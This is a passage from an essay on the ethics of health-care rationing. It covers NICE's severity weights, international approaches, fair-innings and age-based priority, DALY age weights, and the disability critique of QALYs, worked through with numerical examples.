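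These figures are undiscounted, but NICE reduces the value of future QALYs by 3.5 per cent a year, which greatly reduces the absolute shortfall for young patients. If the 30-year-old's QALYs are spread evenly over 50 years with or without the illness, the 42 expected without it fall to about 20 and the 25 expected with it fall to about 12. The absolute shortfall is then only about 8, and the 30-year-old loses the extra weight. The 60-year-old would probably lose it too. If the two remaining QALYs come within the next few years, discounting hardly reduces them, but it reduces the 16 expected without the illness to between 11 and 12. The proportional shortfall drops to about 0.83, just under the cut-off. Only the 80-year-old would clearly keep the extra weight.

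Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, gives an example that supports the same conclusion. A group of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women, could expect 17.35 QALYs without their illness, or 11.96 after discounting. Even if the illness killed them at once, their absolute shortfall would not reach the cut-off of 12. The quality weights that NICE adopted in 2026 raise the discounted figure to 12.69, but this makes little difference, because such patients would qualify through proportional shortfall once they had lost 10.8 QALYs. Under NICE's cut-offs, absolute shortfall can raise a patient's weight only if the patient could expect more than about 14 discounted QALYs without the illness.

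In 2022, NICE's weights replaced a rule that had given about 1.7 times the usual weight to life-extending treatments for patients expected to die within two years. NICE set the new weights using past decisions rather than a theory of priority. OHE explains that NICE chose cut-offs that would have produced the same average weight across those decisions as the old rule. This spread a similar amount of extra weight over more illnesses, but it could not show whether the amount was right. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), NICE and the government have commissioned a larger survey of public preferences that could inform the weights.

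For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses a different weight, which depends on the size of the benefit. The weight rises from 1 for a gain of up to 10 QALYs per patient to 3 for a gain of 30 or more. This rule fits better with the view that large benefits to a few people should outweigh small benefits to many than with prioritarianism. A prioritarian would have no reason to count each QALY for more just because one patient gains many of them.

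### Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden

*The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* (Juth, Gustavsson and Sandman, 2025) names Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as countries that consider severity alongside cost-effectiveness. Their health services will pay more for a given health gain when the illness is more severe, but they measure severity differently.

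Norway chose to measure severity by absolute shortfall. In 2015 a government working group proposed six classes of severity, each four QALYs wide except the highest, which starts at 20, with weights rising from 1 in the lowest class to 3 in the highest. The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall, and its National Health Care Institute published reference values, also in 2015, of up to €20,000 per QALY for a proportional shortfall of 0.1 to 0.4, €50,000 for one up to 0.7 and €80,000 above that.

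| Rule | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 | Patient aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE's weights, without discounting | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Weights in Norway's 2015 proposal | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Highest cost per QALY in the Dutch values of 2015 | €20,000 | €80,000 | €80,000 |

The 30-year-old has the strongest claim in Norway and the weakest in the Netherlands, although both countries say they give priority to severe illness. NICE avoids choosing between the two measures by using whichever is higher.

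Sweden relies more on judgement. In 1997 its parliament adopted three principles, ranking human dignity first, need and solidarity second, and cost-effectiveness third. The agency that decides which drugs to subsidise accepts a higher cost per QALY for more severe conditions, but has no fixed formula for converting shortfall into a weight. The agency can therefore consider suffering that a QALY calculation measures poorly, though patients have more difficulty checking whether it has treated two illnesses alike.

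### Is severity about equality?

Juth and colleagues argue that priority to the worse off, rather than equality, best justifies giving weight to severity. In one argument, they consider a population in which everyone is equally and terribly ill. If severity depended only on comparisons between people, nobody in that population would be severely ill. An egalitarian can avoid this conclusion by also measuring how far each person falls below good health, but that standard involves no comparison between people.

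Another argument concerns a patient called Derek, who is ill while everyone around him is healthy. If they all become as ill as he is, the inequality disappears, and an egalitarian measure would count his illness as less severe even though his health has not changed. The measure can also count a patient's illness as more severe after their health improves, if everyone else's improves more.

Egalitarians also need to decide which inequalities count. They could compare a patient with the average person, with the healthiest person or with everyone who is healthier. They could then look only at the worst off, give everyone's shortfalls equal weight when adding them up, or give the largest ones more weight. Juth and colleagues note that these choices produce nine measures, which can rank the same outcomes differently. Prioritarians need only a weighting function, but they must decide how steep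 it is.

Derek's case seems to pose a problem for NICE, which compares patients with the general population. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the life expectancy of 50-year-old men in England was 1.2 years lower than in 2019. Using the 2020 figures would have made many patients' illnesses look less severe. Wailoo recommends using figures for 2017 to 2019, because the pandemic's long-term effect on mortality is uncertain. NICE can reply that it uses the general population only to estimate what patients could have expected without their illness, not because it matters how well other people are doing.

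Even so, shortfall is an imperfect measure of who is worse off. It ignores past health, so a woman who has been ill since childhood can have the same shortfall as one who fell ill last week. It also measures how much patients have lost rather than how much they have. If the three invented patients had been healthy until now, they would have lifetime totals of 55, 62 and 80.2 QALYs. A prioritarian concerned with whole lives would give the 30-year-old the most weight and the 80-year-old the least, which is roughly what defenders of a fair innings want. NICE's measure makes more sense if priority depends on how badly off people will be from now on.

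Juth and colleagues argue that concerns about equality do not belong in judgments of severity, but they do not claim that equality is irrelevant to health care. Their argument about severity is convincing, since how ill someone is does not seem to depend on how ill other people are. It leaves open whether health services should separately try to reduce the gap in health between rich and poor.

### Weighing health gains by social group

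Economists can use distributional cost-effectiveness analysis to give priority to groups with worse health. They divide the population into social groups, usually by how deprived people's neighbourhoods are, and estimate each group's expected lifetime health. They then work out how much health each group gains from a programme, which depends on who gets the illness, who comes forward for treatment and how well it works for them. From this they subtract the health each group loses because the money is no longer available for other care. Finally, they compare the results using weights that favour groups with less health.

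Suppose the poorer half of a population can expect 60 QALYs over a lifetime and the richer half 70. A common formula gives a QALY for the poorer half (70/60)^ε times the weight of one for the richer half, where ε measures how strongly people object to inequality. At ε = 0 this is the plain sum, and at ε = 1 it is the logarithmic weighting used above. Two invented programmes cost the same:

| | QALYs for the poorer half | QALYs for the richer half | Plain total | Weighted total, ε = 1 | Weighted total, ε = 2 |
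|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme for everyone | 40 | 60 | 100 | 106.7 | 114.4 |
| Programme for poorer areas | 70 | 20 | 90 | 101.7 | 115.3 |

The programme for everyone ranks higher unless ε is above about 1.9. The analysis shows how strongly a health service must object to inequality before it should accept ten fewer QALYs, but it cannot determine the right value of ε.

Miqdad Asaria and colleagues found a similar conflict in a 2015 study of England's bowel cancer screening programme, *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Care Programmes*. They expected screening to improve average health but widen inequality, because fewer people took part in deprived and ethnically diverse neighbourhoods. They compared a basic reminder for everybody with a more intensive one for those neighbourhoods. The basic reminder produced the most total health, but the targeted one did most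 to reduce unfair differences. The better choice depended on how much inequality people would tolerate and which differences they considered unfair.

Because the method assigns weights to groups, a dying patient from a rich area can count for less than a mildly ill patient from a poor one. Severity weights avoid this problem but don't account for social disadvantage. Wailoo notes that if an illness mainly affects poorer people, comparing them with the whole population makes it look more severe than it is, because they would have had shorter lives anyway. An egalitarian might welcome that error, but it helps only patients whose shortfall is near a cut-off.

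NICE lets its committees be more flexible about cost when there is robust evidence that a treatment would substantially affect health inequalities. They must still consider the care that other patients would lose, and they may not use such evidence to recommend a treatment only for people with particular social characteristics. For example, a committee could not limit a drug to poorer patients in order to reduce inequality.

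### What the extra weight costs other patients

The main objection to all these weights is that other people lose health because of them. In the earlier example of a service with £1 million, the leukaemia drug cost £12,500 per QALY and the migraine drug £10,000. If leukaemia patients' QALYs get a weight of 1.7, their drug is assessed as if it cost £7,350 per QALY and moves ahead of the migraine drug. The service then produces 248 QALYs instead of 260. With a weight of 1.2, the leukaemia drug is assessed at £10,400 per QALY and stays behind the migraine drug.

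*NICE's new methods* reports estimates that the drugs NICE recommended between 2009 and 2011 under its old rule for patients near death gave cancer patients about 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496. To make up for that loss, a QALY near the end of life would have to be worth between 1.5 and 2.2 times as much as one for the other patients. The rule's weight of about 1.7 is enough only if the true loss was towards the lower end of the range.

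NICE accepts that its severity weights can reduce the population's total health. Its committees see the expected gain or loss with and without the weights. Suppose a new drug adds one QALY and costs an extra £40,000. If the NHS could have bought a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, other patients lose 1.6 QALYs, and the population is 0.6 QALYs worse off. With a severity weight of 1.7, the drug's one QALY counts as 1.7, which gives a weighted net gain of 0.1. NICE may recommend the drug despite the loss in total health because it sees "an ethical and moral rationale" for valuing some patients' benefits more highly.

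For a prioritarian this reply is sound in principle, because anyone who gives priority to the worse off must sometimes accept a smaller total. But the reply assumes that the people who lose care are less severely ill than those who gain it. NICE does not have complete information about the care that new treatments displace, and it applies the extra weight only to the patients who would get the new drug. In the example, if a tenth of the lost QALYs would have gone to patients who also qualify for a weight of 1.7, the weighted loss is 1.6 × 1.07 = 1.71. This is more than the weighted gain of 1.7, so a consistent prioritarian would reject the drug.

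## Age and the idea of a fair share of life

Shortfall measures ignore the years that patients have already lived. Many people think those years matter, and that a hospital that can save either a 25-year-old or a 70-year-old should save the 25-year-old. They may have any of four reasons:

- Younger patients usually have more years to gain, so treating them produces more health.
- Younger patients have had less life, so treating them makes whole lives more equal.
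- Other people depend most on young and middle-aged adults, so those years are the most useful.
- A prudent person planning a lifetime's care would spend more on reaching old age than on prolonging it.

Suppose four patients will die without a treatment that is certain to work. The treatment would give a 1-year-old and a 20-year-old 25 more years each, a 50-year-old 30 years and an 80-year-old five. The table assumes that a prudent planner would set an age limit of 75 for life-saving care, and it measures usefulness by the DALY age weights explained below.

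| Reason | Order of treatment, by age |
|---|---|
| More years to gain | 50, then 1 and 20 equally, then 80 |
| Fewer years so far | 1, 20, 50, 80 |
| More useful years | 20, 1, 50, 80 |
| Prudent planning | 1, 20 and 50 equally, then 80 |

All four reasons put the 80-year-old last, so people who agree about an extreme case may disagree about most others.

### Harris's fair innings

In *The Value of Life*, John Harris (1985), who devised the survival lottery, begins with an argument against any preference for the young. He argues that people who want to go on living all stand to lose the same thing, the rest of their lives, and that nobody knows how long that will be. Rescuers who pass over someone with six months left therefore do that person the same injustice they would do a healthy teenager by passing them over. If a fire trapped a class of students, it would seem invidious for rescuers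 to shout "youngest first!"

Harris also thought it unfair for someone who has had a long and happy life to compete on equal terms with someone who has not. Under the fair-innings argument, a reasonable life lasts some set span, say 70 years. Everyone younger has an equal claim to a chance of reaching it. Any later years are a bonus that people may have to give up so that others can reach 70.

Harris saw a difficulty with the fair innings argument. If a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis place and both are below the threshold, the hospital should toss a coin. But the 30-year-old can object that 40 years seems a very reasonable span to her. Ever younger patients can make the same objection, until the threshold falls towards zero. Harris considered the reply that a fair innings is all or nothing. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, allowing them four minutes is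 no fairer than allowing three, because most could not finish in either time. He found this only partly convincing, because people also value how far they get in life.

He settled for a vague rule under which a hospital may prefer the younger patient when reasonable people would agree that only one of them is nearing old age. Otherwise it should choose at random. He called even this limited preference a "counsel of despair", for use only when someone must die.

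Michael Lockwood went further and held that age matters at any point in life. In a passage quoted in *QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000), he complained that maximising QALYs "fails to be ageist when it should be". His view avoids an arbitrary line at 70 but favours a patient who is a year younger than another, which Harris thought invidious. *Fair innings* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2025) found that the public was also divided. When a treatment would add the same number of years to either patient's life, about half of respondents chose the younger patient, a third were indifferent and a fifth chose the older.

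Harris also objected to counting life-years, which does not always favour the young. The physician Donald Gould had calculated that Denmark lost 264,000 life-years a year through deaths between the ages of 1 and 70, and concluded that it should spend nothing on prolonging the life of a sick man of 82. Harris answered that a simple procedure that added one year to the life of every Dane in their seventies might gain more life-years than preventing all those earlier deaths.

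### Williams's weights

The economist Alan Williams turned the fair innings into a number. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, measured it in lifetime QALYs rather than years, because a long life in poor health is not a full share. He also replaced Harris's threshold with a gradual weight. As Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, gives the formula, each QALY a patient gains is multiplied by

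(fair innings / patient's expected lifetime QALYs)^(1 + *r*)

where *r* measures how strongly people object to inequality. Williams put the fair innings for British men at 61 QALYs. A man in a professional or managerial job could expect a lifetime total of 66.0 at the age of 20 and 73.9 at 80, since anyone who reaches 80 has already had most of that. If *r* is 0, their weights are 0.92 and 0.83, a difference of only 12 per cent. For the younger man's QALYs to count twice as much, *r* would have to be about 5.

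The weights differ far more when patients are about to die. A 25-year-old who will die without treatment has a lifetime total of 25 and a weight of 61/25 = 2.44, while a previously healthy 70-year-old who will also die without treatment has a weight of 0.87. The older patient would still come first if he stood to gain more than 2.8 times as many QALYs as the younger one, which Harris's rule does not allow.

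Williams accepted that this would disadvantage older people more than maximising health would. Mason and Towse (2008), in *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams*, stress that his reasons were egalitarian. He also applied the conclusion to himself, and Huesch quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

### Daniels's prudent planner

The American philosopher Norman Daniels defended some age limits without comparing how much life different people have had. *Justice between Age Groups* (Daniels, 1983) describes two schemes. Under scheme A, nobody over 70 can have certain expensive life-extending treatments, which leaves enough money to develop many of them for younger patients. Scheme B ignores age, so the health service can afford only one such treatment for everyone who needs it, or several that it rations by lottery.

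Over a lifetime, scheme A gives each person a better chance of reaching 70 in return for a smaller chance of living far past it, although at any one moment it seems to take from the old and give to the young. Daniels concludes that an age limit "operates within a life and not between lives". Rawls's objection to imposing a loss on one person for another's gain therefore does not apply to it, though it would apply to a limit based on race or sex.

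Daniels asks which scheme a prudent person would choose if she did not know her age or what she would value in life. He thinks she would choose A, but a wish to live as long as possible could favour B. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of people reach 75 under A and die at 80 on average, while 75 per cent reach 75 under B and die at 84 on average. If everyone else dies at 50, average life expectancy is 74 years under A and 75.5 under B. She would then choose A only if she cared more about reaching a normal span than about the years after it.

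Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, doubts that all prudent people would divide care across their lives in the same way. Someone who believes in reincarnation might accept an earlier death for better care in youth, while someone who believes it wrong to risk shortening a life might spread care evenly. Daniels later conceded that prudence alone could not settle such questions and also required fair public deliberation. Davies, in *Ageing and terminal illness*, objects that the argument must assume everyone lives to the same age. A woman who dies at 40, for example, has set aside care for an old age she never reaches.

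Daniels limited his conclusion to lifelong arrangements for a whole health system under severe scarcity. It does not support individual hospitals or doctors using their own age limits.

### Age weights in the DALY

Usefulness had its clearest official role in the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which measures health lost to early death and illness. Christopher Murray designed it, and the World Bank used it in the 1990s to estimate the global burden of disease. In that version, a year of healthy life lost at age *x* had the weight

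0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*)

The weight is 0 at birth, 1.11 at age 10 and 1.52 at its peak at 25, then falls to 0.90 at 60 and 0.54 at 80. Tsuchiya explains that the weighting was meant to reflect how people support others in adulthood and depend on them in childhood and old age. In the opening example, the weights over the years gained add up to 35.9 for the 20-year-old, 28.8 for the infant and 24.3 for the 50-year-old, although the 50-year-old gains the most years.

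If supporting others is what counts, a surgeon's years should arguably count for more than a labourer's, as Rescher suggested for dialysis. The DALY's designers left out occupation and income because everyone passes through different ages but not different occupations. This keeps out the prejudices of the Seattle committee, but the weights then ignore what people do, so an 80-year-old who nurses her husband gets the same weight as one who needs nursing.

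The age weights also applied to nonfatal illnesses. A year in bed at 80 counted for little more than a third as much as a year in bed at 30, though it may be just as miserable. This is particularly odd in a statistic that is supposed to describe how much health people lose. The Global Burden of Disease study dropped the weights in its 2010 edition, and Future MD vs COVID's *Principles of Allocation* notes that they have generally disappeared from DALYs.

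### The complete lives system

In 2009, Persad and colleagues proposed the complete lives system as an alternative to QALYs and DALYs. It uses five principles: priority to younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, prognosis, saving the most lives, lotteries and usefulness in saving others. Prognosis matters because a young patient who will soon die even with treatment cannot complete a life. Lotteries decide between patients whose claims are roughly equal, and usefulness counts only in some emergencies, such as a pandemic. The system has no formula for combining these principles.

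In the complete lives system, priority is low for infants, rises steeply through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then falls. This resembles the age-weighting curve used for DALYs, but Persad and colleagues defend theirs on different grounds. They argue that adolescents have received years of education and parental care that would be wasted if they died, and that adolescents have formed plans, which infants have not.

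This fits poorly with the system's concern for people who have had the least life, since infants have had the least. Taken literally, the appeal to investment would also put a well-schooled 16-year-old ahead of one whose parents and teachers had neglected her. The appeal to plans is stronger, because it concerns what the adolescent loses rather than what others have invested. *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010) points out that the critics Kerstein and Bognar also put adolescents before infants, but on a different basis.

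### Is it age discrimination?

In *The rationing debate*, Grimley Evans (1997), a professor of geriatric medicine, argued that the NHS already discriminated against older people, citing substandard treatment of heart attacks that led to premature deaths and avoidable disability. Defenders of age-based priority reply that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through every age. *Systemising triage*, discussing the few pandemic guidelines that used a fair innings approach, says that everyone who is old now was once young enough to have priority.

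The reply works only if the rule stays the same throughout people's lives. An 80-year-old who loses a ventilator to a younger patient today may never have had priority when she was 25. Daniels considered a similar complaint from old people who are refused a treatment that did not exist in their youth. He answered that they had better access to the best treatments available when they were young, and that any lifelong scheme must tolerate some errors. His first answer does not apply to someone who grew up before the scheme began.

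The reply also does not excuse using age carelessly as a sign of frailty. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (2025) found only a moderate correlation between patients' chronological and biological age, but chronological age was the only factor significantly associated with not being admitted to intensive care. The paper defends some use of age, both to spare patients harmful treatment and to give everyone a chance of an equally long and good life. The association alone cannot show which of these reasons, if either, guided the doctors.

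Disputes in 2026 concerned more ordinary care. A letter-writer in The Irish Times objected to cost-cutting that ignored clinical practice (*Denying older patients access to MRI scans in the community is unwise*, 2026). Medical Economics' *Should Medicare's GLP‑1 Bridge program have an upper age limit?* (2026) asked whether an American scheme offering weight-loss drugs for $50 a month should exclude the oldest patients. A limit on the drugs could be justified on medical grounds, though not on grounds of fairness, if they do older patients little good. The fair-innings argument does not support either limit where the care relieves symptoms, because Harris applied it only to saving lives. Daniels's scheme A likewise restricts only life-extending treatment.

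### People who have had less than their age suggests

People in some social groups die earlier on average than people in others. Maximising life-years puts these groups at a disadvantage because their members have fewer years to gain. A single age limit for everyone tends to help them, since fewer of their members reach it. But Tsuchiya observes that age limits in practice follow local life expectancy, so a society in which half the people died before 50 would probably set its limit near 50. If a country set a separate limit for each social group in this way, it would treat the shorter lives of some groups as a fair share.

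Williams's weights address the inequality. A newborn boy in the professional and managerial classes could expect 65.8 QALYs and so would have a weight of 0.93 if *r* is 0. A boy whose group could expect only 55 would have a weight of 1.11. The same reasoning gives men priority over women wherever women can expect more QALYs, and Mason and Towse report that Williams and Tsuchiya explored this implication. The usual defence of age limits fails here, because people do not pass through both sexes or every social class as they pass through different ages.

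Age is also a poor guide to how much good life a person has had. Consider a 70-year-old whose health has had a quality weight of 0.5 since birth. He has had his fair innings under Harris's rule, but under Williams's he has had only 35 QALYs and gets a weight of 1.74, more than a healthy 45-year-old. If treatment gives him ten more years in the same health, he gains only five QALYs, which count as 8.7. A healthy 70-year-old who gains ten QALYs at a weight of 0.87 also scores 8.7. These scores assume *r* = 0, where the extra weight only cancels the penalty for the first patient's poor health. He comes first only if *r* is higher, and at *r* = 1 he leads by 15.2 to 7.6.

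### Ana and Ben again

Ana, Ben and Cleo will all die without the ventilator. If their past years were healthy and *r* is 0, their expected benefits are as follows:

| | Ana, 25 | Ben, 70 | Cleo, 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 25 | 9 | 25.6 |
| Life-years with DALY age weights | 27.8 | 5.6 | 22.8 |
| QALYs with Williams's weights | 61 | 7.8 | 20.8 |

The age weights move Ana ahead of Cleo in life-years. With a threshold of 70, Harris would rule out Ben and toss a coin between the two women, but if Ben were 69, all three would have an equal chance.

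Suppose another illness means that Ana would live only ten more years, to 35. Her expected gain falls to five life-years against Ben's nine, so a hospital that maximises life-years would treat Ben. Ana still scores higher under Williams's weights, by 12.2 to 7.8. Tsuchiya thinks Harris would also choose Ana, because Harris does not count the number of years gained. Yet Harris's stated aim was to give as many people as possible the chance of a fair innings, and Ana will not have one even with the ventilator. Lockwood gives a better reason for treating her, which is that someone who has had 25 years has a stronger claim to the next ten than someone who has had 70.

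## Disability and the equal value of lives

Poor health, like age, can mean that one patient gains less than another from having her life saved. Cleo's poor health is why she ranked below Ana under the QALY rule. Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, argued that a health service that ranks patients this way denies that their lives matter equally.

### From one life to several

Harris accepted QALYs as a way to choose between treatments for the same patient. If a woman would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort, the treatment that gives her the healthy year is better for her. But that preference does not commit her to giving up three uncomfortable years, and dying, so that somebody else can have one healthy year.

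Harris illustrated the difference with seven patients who will all die without treatment. Six would each gain one year of life. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of theirs. If theirs cost £1,000 each (Harris gave no prices), a year of life costs £1,000 for any of the six and about £714 for George. A service that has £5,000 and maximises QALYs would therefore treat George and let the other six die.

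All seven might say they would rather have seven years than one. Harris answered that each is speaking about his or her own life, and that George's seven years are of no use to Fiona. Rawls had made the same complaint about utilitarianism in general. Harris called the result sacrificing six lives for one, a slight overstatement because £5,000 would save only five of the six.

The example also raises a difficulty for Harsanyi's use of an imaginary chooser. With an equal chance of being any of the seven, she can expect one year of life if the service treats George (7/7) and 0.71 years if it treats five of the others (5/7). She would choose to treat George, although this cuts her chance of survival from five in seven to one in seven. Many people would refuse that gamble even if only their own life were at stake.

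In a reply published alongside Harris's article, Alan Williams argued that a given improvement in health should have equal value "no matter who gets it". Harris also defended equality, but he wanted each life to count equally, however long or healthy it would be. He concluded that a health service should save as many lives as it can, and that choosing patients by quality of life or life expectancy is as unwarranted as choosing them by race or sex.

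### Double jeopardy

Harris's best-known objection to QALYs is that they put disabled people in double jeopardy. If an accident leaves a woman with a poor quality of life and she later needs treatment to stay alive, her quality of life lowers her priority for that treatment. As Harris put it, "along come QALYs and finish her off". As in Sen's example, the person who is already worse off receives less.

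Harris compared a paraplegic patient who would survive indefinitely with a patient who would have about five years in full health. The second patient would gain more QALYs only if the quality weight for paraplegia were very low. *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman 2016) uses a weight of 0.55, at which the paraplegic patient would gain more QALYs if he lived for more than about nine years. The disadvantage to disabled patients is clearer when life expectancies are equal. In an example from John and colleagues, Valentina and Deepak each need a liver transplant and would live for 20 years with it. Deepak is paraplegic, so he would gain 11 QALYs and Valentina would gain 20.

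The philosopher Peter Singer and his colleagues John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson defended QALYs against Harris in 1995, pointing out that the method often favours disabled people. Pomona College's *QALY cases* (2015) gives the figures for two of their comparisons, in which every patient has 40 years to live if treatment succeeds.

| Patient | Condition | Quality weight without / with treatment | QALYs gained |
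|---|---|---|---|
| Karen | Paraplegia | 0.50 / 0.75 | 10 |
| Lisa | A limp | 0.95 / 1.00 | 2 |
| Michelle | Paraplegia and heart failure | 0 / 0.50 | 20 |
| Nina | A limp and heart failure | 0 / 0.95 | 38 |

Karen comes before Lisa because Karen's health has more room to improve. But if Michelle and Nina compete for one heart, Nina gets it. Singer and his colleagues accepted this result, arguing that self-interested people, not knowing which patient they would be, would want the heart to go to whoever had the most to gain from living.

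Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position* provides a calculation that they left out, using two patients with the same gains as Michelle and Nina. Under the QALY rule, the chooser can expect 0.5 × 38 = 19 QALYs. If a coin toss decides who gets the heart, she can expect (0.25 × 20) + (0.25 × 38) = 14.5. Her chance of survival is one in two either way, because one of the two patients will get the heart, but the QALY rule ensures that if she survives, she has the better life.

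Harris rejected the argument in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995). According to Pomona College, he held that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal interest in doing so, and that a chooser who does not know which patient she is has no reason to prefer saving one over the other. He added that people behind a veil of ignorance might agree to something unjust, such as slavery, and that Rawls would have them protect whoever is worst off. Singer's group answered in 1996 that a self-interested chooser could consistently adopt the QALY rule even with a 50 per cent chance of being the patient it saves, and the calculation supports them on that point. Harris continued the dispute in *Would Aristotle have played Russian roulette?* (1996), arguing that it is unfair to discriminate against people already disadvantaged by a genetic condition.

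John and colleagues weaken the case for the QALY rule by looking at whole lives. Suppose two 40-year-olds would each live to 80 with treatment. One has had a quality weight of 0.55 since birth, and the other has been healthy.

| Who gets the treatment | Lifetime QALYs of the disabled person | Lifetime QALYs of the healthy person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disabled person | 44 | 40 | 42 |
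| The healthy person | 22 | 80 | 51 |

Harsanyi's chooser saves the healthy person because that gives the higher average. Rawls's chooser saves the disabled person because the worst life then contains 40 QALYs instead of 22. The veil of ignorance therefore cannot settle the dispute until people agree how much risk to accept. The person with 22 QALYs has had both a worse and a shorter life, which is what Harris objected to.

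Transplants for children with Down syndrome raise the same issue. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) cites a study of major American centres that found only 26 such children listed for a heart transplant between 1992 and 2020. Their outcomes were comparable to those of other children, so poor results cannot explain the low number, although it is unclear from the figures how many families or doctors considered a transplant. On Harris's view, these children should have an equal chance of a transplant. Savulescu notes that the same view gives an equal chance to babies with trisomy 18, a more severe condition in which children very often die before adulthood. Many people who accept equal chances for children with Down syndrome will hesitate to extend them to babies with trisomy 18.

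### What a cure adds to a saved life

Giving every saved life the same value creates a problem of its own. Suppose a hospital can treat either Valentina or Deepak, and one version of Deepak's treatment would also cure his paraplegia. Whoever is treated would live for another 20 years.

1. If saved lives count equally whatever their quality, saving Deepak with paraplegia is exactly as good as saving Valentina.
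2. By the same principle, saving and curing Deepak is also exactly as good as saving Valentina.
3. Saving and curing Deepak is therefore exactly as good as saving him without curing him.
4. But the cure makes Deepak better off, and Valentina dies in both cases. The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so saving and curing him must be better.

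The third and fourth steps contradict each other, because no consistent ranking can satisfy both the Pareto principle and the rule that all saved lives count equally whatever their quality. John and colleagues call this the "QALY trap", after a remark by Peter Ubel and colleagues, but the problem does not depend on using QALYs.

One response is to deny that disability makes life worse. John and colleagues agree that the usual weights are far too low for most disabilities, since disabled people rate their own lives much more highly than others expect. If the weight for paraplegia were 0.9, Deepak would gain 18 QALYs from the transplant instead of 11. But a cure would then add only two QALYs over 20 years instead of nine, so raising the weights reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Raising them also does little for people with a condition such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually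 destroys the ability to move and leads to an early death.

Ubel's group proposed treating rescue and cure as separate decisions. A health service would pay nothing extra for a life-saving treatment that also cures a disability, but would pay for the cure on its own. John and colleagues object that the service would then pay more for two treatments, one to save a patient and another to cure him, than for a single treatment that did both.

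Frances Kamm instead gives up the assumption that "as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next. She would toss a coin to decide between saving Valentina and both saving and curing Deepak, but would never save Deepak without curing him if a cure was possible. John and colleagues illustrate a consequence of this view with two patients in an emergency room, one normally healthy and the other chronically ill. Staff are about to toss a coin between them when a third patient arrives, as ill as the second but curable. Under Kamm's procedure, staff now exclude the second patient and toss the coin between the other two. If the healthy patient wins, the second has lost an even chance of survival because the third arrived, even though the third was not treated either.

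Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, accept that a healthier life can have a stronger claim to rescue. In their example, which John and colleagues reproduce, Alice and Beth are otherwise healthy 20-year-olds with a fatal disease. Doctors can give Alice 45 years of life but leave her blind, or give Beth either 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight. Beth strongly prefers the 35 years. Saving Alice would provide a smaller benefit than giving Beth 60 years, but giving Beth the 60 years would pointlessly override her preference. The remaining option is to give Beth 35 years with her sight, although Alice could have lived 45 years blind. Beckstead and Ord think this is the least bad choice, even though it counts Alice's years for less because she would be blind.

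John and colleagues reply that a smaller benefit can matter more if it goes to someone who is worse off. This limits how far the example generalises, but a prioritarian still has no reason to favour Alice, because both women have had 20 healthy years and both will die without treatment.

### Saving lives before improving them

Harris proposed that a health service should normally spend money on improving quality of life only when it can do no more to prevent deaths, with rare exceptions for extreme suffering. He was reacting to figures like Williams's, which ranked hip replacements far above kidney dialysis. He also denied that governments had to choose between the two, and suggested taking the money from defence.

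In *The Contested Value of Life*, Holm points out that Harris's argument could show at most that lives have equal value, not that saving them takes priority over everything else. Children also have a strong claim to an adequate education. People with painful hips value a replacement even though they know it will not lengthen their lives, and a health service that refused them one would have to explain why.

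Saving a life is also hard to define. Before mechanical ventilators, people pumped air by hand into the lungs of patients with polio. Holm asks whether each new person who took over saved the patient's life again. John and colleagues imagine two patients who will both live 20 years at the same total cost, one after seven separate life-saving procedures and the other after one. If a health service counts rescues, the first patient's claim is seven times as strong. Counting people avoids this, but then extending a life by a day counts as much as extending it by 50 years.

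Harris also defended lotteries for life-saving treatment. In *Understanding Harris' understanding of CEA*, Edlin, McCabe and colleagues (2013) tested this with an example of five patients who would benefit equally and whose treatments cost £100, £100, £200, £500 and £1,000. The budget is £1,200. Buying the cheapest treatments first saves four people, while an ordinary draw that continues until the money runs out saves about three and a half on average. But in that draw, patients with cheaper treatments have better chances. Giving all five the same chance requires stopping after one winner, so each has a 20 per cent chance and four people die. Even the patient who needs £1,000 would have a better chance in the ordinary draw. This is a strong objection to strictly equal chances when costs differ, but it does not apply to the case of Michelle and Nina, where one heart can save only one person.

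### Two alternative measures

Health economists have tried to fix the QALY rather than abandon it. According to Healthcare Economist, one alternative, equal value of life-years gained, gives every added year of life a weight of 1 and counts changes in quality only during the years the patient would have lived anyway. In *Health Years in Total*, Basu, Carlson and Veenstra propose adding the change in length of life to the change in its quality, including the change in quality during the added years.

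Cleo has a 0.8 chance of gaining 32 years of life, each weighted at 0.6. The last column covers the case where her treatment would also restore her to full health.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Cleo, if also cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 25 | 9 | 15.4 | 25.6 |
| Equal value of life-years gained | 25 | 9 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Health years in total | 25 | 9 | 25.6 | 35.8 |

Both alternatives rank Cleo equal to a healthy patient with the same chance of the same 32 years, and so just ahead of Ana, but each accepts a different one of the trap's unwelcome conclusions. Equal value of life-years gained then gives no credit for curing her, which violates the Pareto principle. Health years in total gives credit by adding 25.6 × 0.4 = 10.2 for the improvement in quality, but a cured Cleo then scores 35.8, while a patient who was healthy all along scores 25.6 for the same future.

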